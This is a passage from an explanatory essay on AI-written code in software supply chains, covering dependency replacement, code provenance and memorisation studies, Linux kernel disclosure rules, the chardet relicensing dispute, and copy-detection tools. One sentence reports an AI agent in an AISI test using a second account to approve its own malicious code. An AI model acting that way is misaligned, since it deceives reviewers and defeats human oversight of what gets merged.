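The replacement might also have a flaw that verparse never had. A simple parser could split "2.0.0-beta.1" at the dots and keep the leading number from each of the first three parts, which gives 2.0.0. But by the usual rules, a beta comes before the finished version, so a site that required at least 2.0.0 because of a security fix would accept a beta without the fix. Tests exposed similar mistakes with prerelease versions by Singla and Davis's agent, but the photo site might never discover the flaw without such a test.

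### When each side is right

The strongest practical objection is that a replacement loses the years of bug reports, tests and decisions about odd cases that come with a widely used package, along with the later corrections that users get by updating. zwischenzugs replies that AI tools can now check local code with little effort. They can, but they need correct answers to check it against. A team can get many of these by running the old package and the new code on thousands of generated inputs and comparing the results, a method Singla and Davis suggest for future work. This would probably catch the beta mistake. It would miss version A's slow search unless the team also measured the time, and it can't reveal a bug that the old package and the new code share.

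Opinions differ on whether the lack of alerts is a drawback. zwischenzugs sees a benefit in local code not setting off scanners or needing an SBOM entry. This is fair when the alerts concern functions the project never calls, as many would for a site that uses three of lodash's 306 exports. But avoiding those alerts doesn't justify leaving adapted code out of the inventory. Mosajjal argues in *AI Coding May Change Which Dependencies We Keep* that an SBOM should still list third-party code a team has incorporated, and that fewer lockfile entries don't by themselves show lower risk.

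Private code does have one advantage, because a flaw in the photo site's parser works only on that site, while an attacker who finds a flaw in semver can try it on thousands of projects. Pointers Gone Wild notes that language models can now automate the search for vulnerabilities, so this advantage is shrinking. The same essay favours fewer dependencies but criticises people who accept AI-written code without reviewing it. A team that replaces a package with unreviewed AI-written code still relies on code it hasn't read.

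Being able to rewrite code quickly solves only part of the maintenance problem. An agent could regenerate the version parser in minutes after each upstream fix, but somebody first has to notice the fix and decide whether it matters, which often doesn't happen with vendored copies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has similarly warned that when companies replace online services with their own AI-written software, the result can be unreliable and hard to maintain, according to an article in The Record quoted by GRC.

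How much maintenance the code needs depends on what it does. A function that pads a number with zeros will still have to do the same thing in ten years. Time zone code needs updating whenever a government changes its clocks, and AI companies keep changing the interfaces that LiteLLM connects to. A team that reproduced all of LiteLLM would have to keep updating its version indefinitely, though a team that calls only one company's models might manage with a short file of its own.

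Both sides are wary of replacing cryptography code. zwischenzugs advises against writing one's own, and Mosajjal would be reluctant to replace it or the code for a communication protocol. Parsers are less clear-cut, because the danger depends on who writes the input. A parser that reads only the team's own settings file can fail without much harm, but one that reads text from strangers has to withstand deliberate attacks, and passing an ordinary test suite is little evidence that it can.

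The photo site could therefore sensibly replace a package it uses only to pad invoice numbers, especially if this also removes a dozen transitive packages. It should keep packlet, because that code handles files from strangers, and packlet's users at least receive an advisory when somebody finds a flaw.

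## Can AI-generated code be traced to where it came from?

AI-generated code can usually be traced only in part, and mostly when somebody kept a record while the agent was working. An auditor may want to know which model or agent wrote a line, which existing code it reproduces, and which person reviewed it, and each question needs its own evidence. For example, a label on a commit might correctly name the agent without showing that the agent reproduced the code from a project with a known flaw.

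### What Git records

Suppose Ana, a developer on the photo-sharing team, asks an agent to compress album downloads. The agent writes the code on her laptop and commits it. Git takes the author's name and email address from her settings, so the commit might look like this:

```text
Author: Ana Silva <ana@photosite.example>
Date:   Tue Dec 1 10:14:22 2026 +0000

    Compress album downloads

    Assisted-by: LLM
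    Reviewed-by: Ben Okafor <ben@photosite.example>
```

The last two lines are trailers, short labelled notes at the end of a commit message. LLM stands for large language model. Git stores trailers as ordinary text and doesn't check them. Ana could have deleted the first, and the agent could have written the second without Ben seeing the code.

Programmers often use the command "git blame" to find out who last changed a line. Here it would show Ana's name on every line the agent added, even if the agent had copied the whole compressor from a public project, because Git doesn't search other repositories for the same code.

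Ana can sign her commits cryptographically, but a signature only shows that the signer had access to her key, which an agent on her laptop may also have. GitHub's record of who approved a pull request is better evidence of review than a trailer, because the approval is tied to an account. However, that account may not belong to an independent person. The agent in AISI's test used a second account to vouch for its own malicious code.

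### When a model reproduces existing code

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in its training data. It doesn't keep an index of the files it learned from, so it has no reliable way to look up the source of a line it writes. Sometimes it reproduces part of a file, which researchers call memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists several definitions. To test for one of them, discoverable memorisation, researchers give a model the beginning of a training example and check whether it continues with exactly the same text.

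Testing for an exact match misses copies in which even one variable name has changed. A looser test can wrongly count code as copied, because programmers often write similar code independently. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tried to address both problems in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. They took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the training data of four open models and kept those that seemed to contain meaningful logic, such as a company's business rules. They then gave each model a function's opening line and up to 250 tokens (short pieces of text) of the code before it, and let the model write the rest.

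The researchers looked for two kinds of match:

| Kind of match | How they measured it | Share of functions memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same text | A score of at least 0.75 for shared sequences of one to four tokens | 0.3% to 1.0% |
| Same behaviour, different text | The same results on at least 80% of test inputs, with a text score below 0.75 | 0.3% to 3.4% |

In both cases, a function counted as memorised only if a reference model failed the same test. The reference was normally an earlier version of the model that hadn't yet trained on the data. This control made a large difference on one set of Python functions, where the largest model, OLMo-3-32B, produced nearly the same text 1.6% of the time, but its earlier version already did so 1.2% of the time. Only 0.5% of the functions met the full definition of memorised.

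The researchers had a coding agent run the original function and the model's version on about ten inputs. They measured behavioural similarity as the fraction of inputs that gave identical results, where results included errors, changed data and written files as well as the returned value. In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo-3-32B wrote a differently organised function that had the same values and matched the original on 80% of the inputs, while the earlier version matched on none.

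A search for similar text would miss most cases like this. Of the functions that passed the behaviour test, 92.2% had too little text in common with the original to pass the text test. Similar text was also a poor guide to behaviour, since 66.9% of the functions with similar text behaved differently, often because the two versions shared only comments or routine code. An auditor who finds matching text still has to check whether the important part matches.

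The 1% and 3% figures are shares of selected training functions, not of all AI-written code. The models were also given the original's surrounding code as a hint, which an agent working on the photo site normally wouldn't have. The reference models were imperfect because the later versions had trained on other data as well, so some apparent memorisation may just reflect better programming ability.

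On the other hand, the largest of the four models, with 32 billion parameters, showed rates of memorised behaviour 20% to 70% higher than a 7-billion-parameter version. None of the four was a leading commercial model. Meeus and colleagues mention that OpenAI retracted SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug fixes, after finding that frontier models reproduced the reference fixes exactly or almost exactly. This shows that leading models can reproduce existing code, but widely discussed test answers are probably easier to memorise than an obscure compression library.

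Even a proven case of memorisation may not have a single source. Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced in different words had an average of 83 variants in the training data with similar meaning but different text, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. The model may have learned from many of these variants. An auditor could reasonably list several possible sources, but naming one as the original might give a false impression of certainty.

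Much of what models memorise is also of little interest to an auditor. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025), control-flow statements such as "if" and "for" were the second most commonly memorised kind of code, at 25.2%. Models also memorised licence notices, probably because many repositories contain them. A reproduced licence notice can be misleading, since the code below it may come from a different project.

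Meeus and colleagues also tested faster ways to find matching behaviour, because running the code took an average of two to five minutes per function, depending on the language. The best method, asking another language model whether two functions were equivalent, found 68% of the real matches and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Real matches made up about 2% of the functions in that test, so roughly four in ten flagged functions would be false alarms. The method also requires a suspected original to compare with, and an auditor who has only Ana's compressor doesn't have one.

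### Old flaws and wrong licences in training data

If a model reproduces existing code, the version it learned may be out of date. Jahanshahi and Mockus looked for outdated versions in The Stack v2, a public collection of source code for training models. They used blob hashes to find each file in World of Code, then checked whether any project had later changed it. They examined both the full collection and a smaller version filtered to remove duplicates and low-quality files.

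| Result | Full collection | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| Unique file versions | 583 million | 87 million |
| Had a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Replaced in a bug fix, among those with a newer version | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Also appeared in another project | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| Credited to the wrong project, among those in several projects | 67.4% | 61.8% |

The smaller version contained 19,944 files, about one in 4,400, that developers later changed in commits mentioning a CVE number. These commits mentioned 6,947 different CVEs. The researchers describe the files as vulnerable, but some may not be, since a developer can fix a flaw and change an unrelated file in the same commit. The median date of the updates was June 2020, so many of the newer versions had been available for years when The Stack v2 came out in 2024.

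The researchers treated the earliest project in World of Code that contained a file as its origin. For most files that appeared in several projects, The Stack v2 listed a different project as the source. Human copying makes this predictable, since He and colleagues found a recorded source for only 4.3% of copied files. Even a better tracing tool that correctly matched Ana's compressor to a file in the collection might therefore name the wrong project.

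Licences can be wrong for the same reason. The Stack v2 is supposed to contain code with a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, or with no identified licence. But about 286,000 files in the smaller version, or about 0.3%, seem to come from projects with restrictive licences, which impose more conditions. The estimate assumes that each project's licence covers all its files, which isn't always true.

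The study is good evidence that carefully filtered training data can contain known flaws and licensing mistakes. It doesn't show that models repeat them, and Jahanshahi and Mockus acknowledge that nobody has directly tested this. A model trained on both the old and the corrected version of a function might write either one. Multiplying the share of vulnerable files by a memorisation rate wouldn't give a useful estimate of how often models reproduce vulnerable code, because they memorise some files much more readily than others.

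### Ways to identify the agent

Trailers are the easiest way to find AI-written commits, but people often leave them out, so a commit without one isn't necessarily human work.

An agent's session log can be much more informative because it may contain the developer's requests, the files the agent opened and the commands it ran. For example, it could show that the agent read packlet's source before writing a new compressor, but it can't show what the model drew from its training data. Logs usually stay on a developer's computer or an AI company's servers, and they can contain credentials like those the Cursor attacker found. A team that wants to keep this evidence could save a short summary with the code and restrict access to the full log.

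A signed build record can identify the workflow and commit used to build a program, but not who or what wrote the code. If an agent wrote the code but the commit lists a developer as the author, an auditor who follows the record will find the developer's name, even though the record itself is accurate.

When no record shows where code came from, a classifier can try to identify AI-written code from its style, such as its variable names, comments and layout. A developer can easily change these features by renaming variables or running a formatting tool, and a newer model might write differently from the ones the classifier learned from. The classifier's accuracy on unedited code from familiar models is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a real repository.

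A classifier can also produce many false alarms when humans wrote most of the code. Suppose an old project has 10,000 functions, 200 of them written by AI, and a classifier catches 90% of the AI-written functions but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would correctly flag 180 functions and wrongly flag 490, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. If editing reduced the share it caught to 50%, it would find only 100 of the AI-written functions and still wrongly flag 490 others. Even a correct result wouldn't identify the code's source or who reviewed it.

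### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

Projects can avoid some of this guesswork by asking contributors to disclose their use of AI. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects ban or heavily restrict AI-written contributions, but gives no count. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, allows them, and its disclosure rule changed twice in 2026.

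According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code*, the Linux project adopted a formal policy in April. It required contributors to name the agent and model version in an "Assisted-by" trailer, such as "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus".

Many kernel developers disliked this. In July, Jonathan Corbet circulated a patch by Christian Brauner that replaced the names with "LLM". Brauner complained that naming models gave software companies free advertising and told developers little (Corbet, 2026, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*). Another developer, Theodore Ts'o, noted that some contributors use unreleased models whose names are secret (quoted in Carvalho Chehab, 2026). At least one maintainer was already deleting the trailers before accepting patches. By September, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* page asked only for "Assisted-by: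 LLM".

The shorter trailer didn't last either. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits for Linux 7.3 included it, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it. Sasha Levin proposed removing the trailer in October, and by November the Linux kernel documentation no longer mentioned it.

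| Period in 2026 | What the rule asked for | What a later auditor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| April to July | Agent, model version and any special analysis tools | Which model helped, if the contributor complied |
| By September | "LLM" and any special analysis tools | That some model helped |
| By November | No trailer, but a description of how the contributor made the patch | Whatever the contributor wrote, if the auditor can find it |

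The Linux kernel still has a separate disclosure policy in its documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*. It covers cases such as a chatbot writing a new function, or an agent generating a file that a person then cleans up. Spelling corrections and simple renaming are exempt. Contributors should explain which tools they used, which parts of the patch the tools affected and how they tested the result. They should also include the prompts if a few prompts produced most of the code.

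These details would be far more useful than a trailer, but they may end up somewhere an auditor doesn't look. The guidelines mention both the commit message and the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers at a summit in October agreed that the commit message didn't need this information and suggested the cover letter instead. Git doesn't automatically store that email with the code, so somebody investigating a flaw in 2030 might have to find it in a mailing-list archive.

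The guidelines also don't direct contributors to search for existing code that resembles the AI's output. Maintainers may ask how a model was trained, but a contributor using a commercial model probably can't give much detail.

Responsibility for review is clearer. Only a person may add a "Signed-off-by" trailer, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code. That person must also review everything the AI wrote and take responsibility for it. This gives an auditor somebody to ask, though it doesn't prove how carefully that person read the code. Posch reports that the kernel project also runs several leading models on each patch to look for problems.

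### The chardet dispute

A March 2026 dispute over the Python library chardet shows how much can remain uncertain even when everybody knows which model wrote the code. Chardet detects which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim wrote it, and Dan Blanchard had maintained it for many years. Unlike the permissive MIT licence, chardet's licence, the LGPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same licence. Meeker explains in *The Chardet Controversy* that the LGPL had kept chardet out of Python's standard library, the collection of modules that comes with the language.

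On 2 March, Blanchard released chardet 7.0.0 under the MIT licence. He had used Claude to rewrite the library while keeping its name and public interface. Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. Corbet (2026) reports in *The relicensing of chardet* that Pilgrim argued this wasn't a "clean room" rewrite. In a clean room rewrite, the people writing the new code have never seen the original, but Blanchard knew the old code well.

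Blanchard replied that a clean room is only one way to produce independent code. He said he had started in an empty repository without the old source and told Claude not to base anything on code under the LGPL or the related GPL. He had then reviewed and tested every part of the new code, and a comparison tool found almost no similarity with earlier versions. Ronacher (2026), in *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, similarly describes a rewrite based only on the library's interface and tests. Ronacher acknowledges that he also wanted chardet to have a different licence.

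The separation may not have been complete. Corbet reports that Simon Willison, a software developer, noticed that Claude had accessed the LGPL source at one point. Claude's training data also almost certainly included earlier versions of chardet. A low similarity score doesn't prove that the new code is independent of the old, because a faithful translation into another programming language would also score low.

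These doubts don't show that the new version breaks the licence. Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, as seeing no basis at that point for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to be released under the LGPL. As far as Fontana knew, nobody had identified any copyrightable material that survived from the old version. Code can be influenced by an earlier program without being a copy of it under copyright law, and no court had ruled on this case.

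Chardet has better records than most AI-written code. Willison notes that the repository contains Claude Code's planning documents, including one that covers the rewrite stage by stage. An auditor can learn which model wrote the new version, who says they reviewed it and what the agent planned to do. But the records can't show how much Claude relied on versions of chardet it had seen in training, which is one of the main points in dispute.

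### Does it help to know that AI wrote a line?

Disclosing AI use can help a reviewer before the code goes in. In July, before he came to support removing the trailer, the senior kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman wanted to keep it as a "signal" that he should review a patch as AI-assisted work. Another maintainer used disclosure to decide how and when to review a patch. For both purposes, a note in the cover letter works as well as a permanent trailer.

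The label is less useful if it doesn't show how much the AI did. One participant in the same discussion asked whether it should cover both a patch that a model wrote from a single request and one that a person had carefully checked. An auditor would want to treat these very differently, but both would carry the same "Assisted-by: LLM" label.

If researchers discovered years later that a particular model often made a particular mistake, such as using predictable random numbers for private addresses, a team could use labels to find that model's commits. But the labels would need to include the model's name and version, which the kernel stopped requesting in July. Searching all of the code for the mistake would also be safer, since people make it too.

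Tracing AI-generated code could also help with copyright. LPAR notes that US applicants are expected to identify the AI-generated parts of a work when they register it, which is a good reason to keep records. Unlabelled new patches don't remove the copyright in decades of older, human-written code, so LPAR goes too far when it argues that mixing unlabelled AI code into Linux will make the Linux licence unenforceable.

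The label alone adds little to a security audit. Marking the 70 lines that replaced verparse "Assisted-by: LLM" wouldn't connect them with the later advisory, but a note of the package and version would. The name of a reviewer who remembers testing unusual inputs would also help. The note and the name would be just as useful if Ana had written the 70 lines herself.

A missing label can mislead an auditor. Suppose AI helped with 500 of a project's 1,000 commits, but only 100 of those 500 have the trailer. Then 400 of the 900 unlabelled commits, or about 44%, are also partly AI-written. An auditor who checked only the labelled commits would examine a fifth of the AI-assisted commits, all from the contributors who were most careful about disclosure.

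## How can copies be found, checked and kept up to date?

An auditor without labels or logs can still compare a project's code with published code. This works well for exact and lightly edited copies, but often fails if an AI model has thoroughly rewritten the code. Once a team knows where a copy came from, a short script can check it on every build. Keeping the copy up to date is harder, because someone may have to adapt each security fix to code that has changed.

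### Matching whole files

The search that needs the least computation looks up each file's blob hash in an index of public code. False matches are very unlikely, but the same file may appear in hundreds of projects, so the tool still has to work out which one is the source.

He and colleagues scored each candidate project on its age, popularity and activity, on whether its owner's name resembled the author's, and on whether it was a known upstream project. One of the researchers checked 502 results by hand and found that 89.5% were right. Nearly half of the errors occurred because the real source wasn't in World of Code.

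An edited file won't match, but packlet's other files still can. A copy of a single edited file leaves nothing to match.

### Winnowing, worked by hand

To find an edited file, a tool has to compare smaller pieces. A common method is winnowing, which Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken introduced in their 2003 paper *Winnowing*. MOSS, a service for detecting plagiarism in programming assignments, uses it.

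Take the statement from packlet that rejects a block of data if it is too long:

```c
if (h->length > room) return PACKLET_TOO_LONG;
```

The tool splits this into tokens, the smallest meaningful units of code, and replaces every name with the same letter. That leaves eleven tokens:

```text
if  (  V  ->  V  >  V  )  return  V  ;
```

It then hashes every overlapping group of k tokens. In this example k is 3, so there are nine groups. Real tools use much larger hashes, but this example uses a simple one. The tokens have the numbers `if` = 1, `(` = 2, `V` = 3, `->` = 4, `>` = 5, `)` = 6, `return` = 7 and `;` = 8. Each group therefore forms a three-digit number, and its hash is the remainder after dividing that number by 97.

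| Group | Number | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| if ( V | 123 | 26 |
| ( V -> | 234 | 40 |
| V -> V | 343 | 52 |
| -> V > | 435 | 47 |
| V > V | 353 | 62 |
| > V ) | 536 | 51 |
| V ) return | 367 | 76 |
| ) return V | 673 | 91 |
| return V ; | 738 | 59 |

Finally, the tool slides a window of w hashes along the list and keeps the smallest hash in each window (the rightmost one if there is a tie). With w = 4:

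```text
26 40 52 47   keep 26
40 52 47 62   keep 40
52 47 62 51   keep 47
47 62 51 76   keep 47 (the same one)
62 51 76 91   keep 51
51 76 91 59   keep 51 (the same one)
```

The statement's fingerprints are therefore 26, 40, 47 and 51. On random data, winnowing keeps about 2/(w + 1) of the hashes, or 40% in this example, which makes a large index much smaller. It still always detects any shared run of at least w + k − 1 tokens, which is six here.

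Renaming has no effect. A copy that says "if (hdr->size > space) return ERR;" has the same eleven tokens and the same four fingerprints.

A small edit changes the fingerprints near it. Suppose a developer replaces > with >=, which is a new token numbered 9. Three of the nine groups change, and the list of hashes becomes 26, 40, 52, 51, 5, 63, 76, 91, 59. The fingerprints are now 26, 5 and 59, so only 26 still matches. Even that match wasn't guaranteed, because the longest unchanged run is five tokens and the guarantee requires six. In a file with thousands of tokens, all but a few fingerprints would still match after the same edit.

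But a security fix can be just as small an edit, so the vulnerable and corrected versions of a file may have nearly identical fingerprints. A match is therefore good evidence of copying but doesn't show whether the copy still has the flaw.

### Finding the source commit

Trail of Bits built Vendetect, a free tool that uses winnowing to compare two repositories. It then compares the copy with many earlier versions in the source project's Git history and reports the commit the code most likely came from. With an unlabelled copy of packlet, a reviewer could use that commit to choose which version to download for the comparison that exposed the extra line.

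Trail of Bits tried Vendetect on Glass, a startup's product whose developers had copied an open-source program called Cheating-Daddy and removed the comments. The comparison took about ten seconds on a laptop and found extensive copying. Vendetect can also produce output for automated checks.

The tool's main limitation is that the user has to name the suspected source. If the copied files are identical in two commits, their content also can't show which commit a developer copied. Trail of Bits gives no precision or recall figures, and one clear case of copying is weak evidence of how well the tool would work on harder cases.

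### Searching by function

An auditor who doesn't already suspect a particular library needs a database of code from as many projects as possible. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one for C in *Effective Construction of Feature Database of Fingerprinting Functions for Code-Clone SCA*. They removed the comments from each function, standardised its names and hashed the result. A renamed function still matches, but one with an added line doesn't. If somebody has edited one of packlet's functions, the auditor can still identify the library from the others.

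A tool can't identify copies from projects missing from its database. Earlier research tools used about 12,000 repositories, all with at least 100 stars on GitHub. Zhu and colleagues chose 193,000 repositories with about 62 million distinct functions, which raised recall (the share of real copies that a tool finds) by 22.65%. Their initial list of C repositories dates from June 2023, so the database needs regular rebuilding to cover newer code.

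A less resource-intensive way of choosing repositories reached 89.67% recall and 86.69% precision (the share of reported copies that are real) on Go. At those rates, a project with 100 copies would get about 103 reports. Roughly 14 of them would be wrong, and about 10 copies would be missed.

Other tools compare larger units. *JC-Finder* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) matched whole Java classes and found copied libraries in 789 of 7,947 GitHub projects, or about 10%.

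Function hashes work poorly on compiled programs. *Behavioral Containment* (2026) describes a test of VUDDY, an older function-hashing tool, on source code that a decompiler had reconstructed from compiled programs. VUDDY found no matches, so it would be little help in finding a library that build tools had merged into a program.

A looser comparison can find copies that have been edited. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) presents a collection of vulnerable code and groups functions that share at least 80% of their five-token sequences. In C and C++, this put 46,708 entries into 20,864 groups of near-duplicates. The collection also flags 4,682 entries where copies of the same code had conflicting labels, typically because developers had reversed a fix or copied an unfixed function elsewhere.

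Bui, Tun and colleagues (2025), in *VulCoCo*, tried to find out whether a similar function still has the original's flaw. Their system works in three steps:

1. A model converts each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar code. The system uses these lists to find functions that resemble a known vulnerable one.
2. It discards any function that is closer to the corrected version.
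3. Claude Sonnet 4 reads the remaining functions and decides whether they are still vulnerable.

The system found a flaw from 2015 in radare2, a tool for analysing programs. The developers had renamed and reformatted a function from another project, which hid the copy from older detectors. Overall, the system found more than seven times as many vulnerable copies as FIRE, an earlier tool.

The researchers sent 400 fixes to 284 projects. Maintainers merged 75, and 15 of the flaws received new CVE numbers. The merge rate doesn't measure the system's precision, because maintainers often ignore correct reports. The researchers' benchmark may also favour their system, since Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote most of the altered functions and judged them. Each candidate also needs a call to a paid model, which would be expensive for a large codebase if the earlier steps let too many candidates through.

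### What AI rewriting does to these methods

In the chardet dispute, the maintainer supported his claim of independence with a similarity score of 1.29% from JPlag, a tool that looks for long runs of matching tokens. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a score can prove. They gave agents the full source of Python projects and asked them to rewrite the code, then repair it until it passed a fixed set of tests.

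The similarity depended heavily on the instructions. On one project, five agents followed three different prompts. The median similarity was 64% when the prompt asked for new names but the same file layout, 51% when it also asked for a different programming style, and 22% when it asked for a new design. A typical rewrite took 18 minutes, plus 15 minutes for repairs.

The researchers then had three agents each redesign six projects three times. Of the 54 redesigns, 42 scored below 25%. But scores varied widely even with the same agent, project and prompt. Claude's three runs on the Algo project scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. For every combination of agent and project, at least one of the three runs scored 17.2% or less. Someone who wants a low score can therefore run an agent several times and publish the version that scores lowest.

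Unrelated projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, and 22 of the 54 rewrites scored no higher than that against their own originals. A high score is good evidence of copying, but a low score can come from either independent code or a rewrite by an agent that had the original open.

Moumoula and colleagues also looked for more durable traces, such as the outside libraries a program uses. Rewrites kept 54% of the original's libraries, compared with 10% for unrelated projects, but programs written independently for the same purpose also shared 54%. A face-swapping program, for example, needs much the same libraries whoever writes it. The researchers had only one independent program per project, all by the same person, so a better signal may exist. In their experiment, only the session records showed that the agents had seen the originals.

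| Method | Renamed copy | Small edit | Thorough AI rewrite | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob hashes | Misses edited files | Misses edited files | Misses it | Right source for 89.5% of 502 copies (He and colleagues) |
| Winnowing | Finds it | Usually finds it | Unreliable | None for Vendetect |
| Function hashes | Finds it | Misses edited functions only | Probably misses it | 86.69% precision, 89.67% recall in Go (Zhu and colleagues) |
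| Embeddings and a language model | Finds it | Often finds it | Uncertain | 75 of 400 fixes merged (Bui and colleagues) |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A sensible order is to start with blob hashes, which take almost no compute, then use function hashes on whatever remains, and save the language model for code that handles untrusted input.

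### Rebuilding a copy to check it

When the team knows the source, it no longer needs a similarity score. It can rebuild the copy and require an exact match. For packlet, the team would record the repository's address and the full commit hash, and save each local change as a patch file. An automated job would then run:

```sh
set -e
git clone "$SOURCE" /tmp/packlet
git -C /tmp/packlet checkout "$COMMIT"
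git -C /tmp/packlet apply "$PWD"/vendor/patches/packlet/*.patch
diff -r --exclude=.git /tmp/packlet vendor/packlet
```

These commands download packlet, select the recorded commit, apply the team's patches and compare the result with the vendored folder. The last command fails if anything differs, which stops the build. The extra line in the packlet update would have failed this check. An attacker could instead add the line as a patch, but a reviewer would then see a one-line patch rather than a 40,000-line update.

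Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, keeps a similar record, preferably in a separate README.chromium file for each copied library. The file for Lit, a JavaScript library, lists the address, version (3.0.2), full commit hash and licence. It also records that developers update the copy manually, that it isn't critical to security and that it ships with the product. Another file marks a library as security-critical and automatically updated by a tool.

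A "Local Modifications" field lists the changes Chromium's developers have made to a copied library. According to Chromium's template, they should write "None" if the copy is unmodified, and files that only connect the library to Chromium's own tools don't count as modifications. They should also give the lower version number if a copy falls between two public releases, because a false alarm is better than a missed vulnerability.

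A description in words is less useful than a patch file because a script can't apply it. But under Chromium's instructions for Abseil, a C++ library, the reviewer reruns the update script for the stated commit and verifies that it changes nothing. This is close to the automated check above, though a person has to remember to do it.

Old records can be hard to complete. Chromium now requires a commit hash for every dependency with a Git repository. For a library called javalang, a Chromium developer inferred the hash from the version number. That is a reasonable guess, but somebody still has to compare the files to confirm it.

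The check itself is cheap, usually a download and a few seconds of computing. Most of the cost comes at the beginning, when a team has to identify an old copy's source and separate years of edits into patches. The check can also fail in several ways:

- Upstream may delete its repository, so the team should keep its own mirror.
- A tag can move to a different commit, so the record needs the full commit hash.
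- Generated files may differ if the team uses another version of the generator.
- An attacker may change the recorded address to their own fork, so a person should approve any change to it.

Like Yarn's cache check, the job should also run from settings that a pull request's author can't edit, though a malicious upstream release would still pass.

### Learning that a copy needs a fix

A faithful copy can still contain a known flaw, so someone has to check it against new advisories. One way is to compare its blob hashes with those of known vulnerable files. Reid and colleagues start from the commit that fixed a flaw, treat every earlier version of the changed files as vulnerable and every later one as fixed, and look for both kinds in the latest version of each project. If a project contains neither, its status is unknown.

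That third result is common. For a flaw in QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, the researchers found 3,767 vulnerable projects, 21 fixed ones and 2,361 (38% of the total) whose status was unknown. Somebody would have to read the code in each of the unknown projects to determine its status.

The method can also raise false alarms. When developers fixed a flaw in the RIOT operating system, they changed a test file in the same commit. Reid and colleagues counted a project as vulnerable if it had an old version of either the fixed file or the test file, so an outdated test file alone would have been enough to flag it.

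For C and C++, the vulnerability database OSV estimates which version of a library a team has copied, then looks up that version's flaws. OSV's *Using the determineversion API to find C/C++ vulnerabilities* (2023) demonstrates this on libxml2, a library for reading XML files. Versions 2.11.3 and 2.11.4 both scored about 0.718, and OSV chose 2.11.3 because it had 113 matching files and 2.11.4 had 112. The uncertainty did no harm here because the flaw OSV found affected both versions. If 2.11.4 had fixed the flaw, whether the team received a warning would have depended on a difference of one file.

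OSV later added ranges of vulnerable commits to more than 30,000 advisories. Its free scanner then found flaws in several libraries that OpenCV, an image-processing project, had copied, including libjpeg, libpng and libtiff. The scanner is a large improvement on those that read only lockfiles, and developers don't have to do anything extra to use it.

However, OSV's *POST /v1experimental/determineversion* says the service can identify only libraries that take part in OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for automatically testing open-source software. The scanner may also miss some vulnerabilities, according to OSV's *Supported Languages and Lockfiles*. In 2024, a user reported that the scanner had mistaken two testing libraries in the WebKit browser engine for an unrelated project called valijson. If the photo-sharing team has applied only the security fix from packlet 1.4.3, the estimated version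 could still be 1.4.2, which would produce a false alarm.

### Can AI systems port the fix?

A team that hasn't changed its copy can replace the old files with the new release. Otherwise, somebody may have to port the fix, which means adapting upstream's patch to the team's version. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting*, tested five tools on this task. PortGPT, an agent running GPT-4o, did best. The table shows how often its fix matched or was equivalent to the project developers' own fix on 634 recent cases.

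| What the fix needed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No changes | 85.2% |
| A different position in the file | 74.4% |
| Different names or syntax | 49.4% |
| A different structure | 24.0% |

Of these cases, 118 involved moving a fix from one repository to another, the task most like updating a vendored library. PortGPT succeeded on 62.7% of them. It took an average of 2.2 minutes and $0.38 per case, so the computing cost is trivial compared with the cost of a developer's time.

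The researchers told PortGPT which function to fix, which a team with a rearranged copy might have to find out first. But GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably do better. In *BackportBench* (2025), an agent running the newer GPT-5 solved 126 of 202 porting tasks (62.4%), though the tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable.

*Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) reports attempts to fix 12,000 configuration files that define how GitHub builds and tests a project. Pasting in the original fix worked for 18.0% of the files, and updating a single dependency worked for 13.0%. Asking a language model to rewrite the whole file worked for 49.5% with Gemini and 33.7% with GPT. A model's fix counted only if the versions it named existed.

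A failed port can do more harm than no port if the team believes it removed the flaw. The best safeguard is a test that triggers the flaw, which should fail on the old copy and pass on the new one. The team's other tests should still pass. Yang and colleagues had such tests for 45 cases. Running the code and comparing it with the developers' fix both gave PortGPT a success rate of 80%, but the two methods disagreed about two cases. A reviewer who only compares the port with upstream's patch can therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

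### A package manager for undeclared code

Finding, checking and updating copies currently takes several tools. He et al. propose combining these jobs in an "implicit dependency manager", which would do for copied files what npm does for declared packages. They have tested methods for much of this manager, but nobody has built the parts that would act on the results.

| Job | Progress so far |
|---|---|
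| Detect copied files | Tested, but only for exact copies |
| Classify each copy | Tested, with an AI model |
| Recover the source and the reason for copying | Partly successful: the source is usually recoverable, the reason rarely |
| Apply a suitable policy | Not built |
| Send alerts | Not built |

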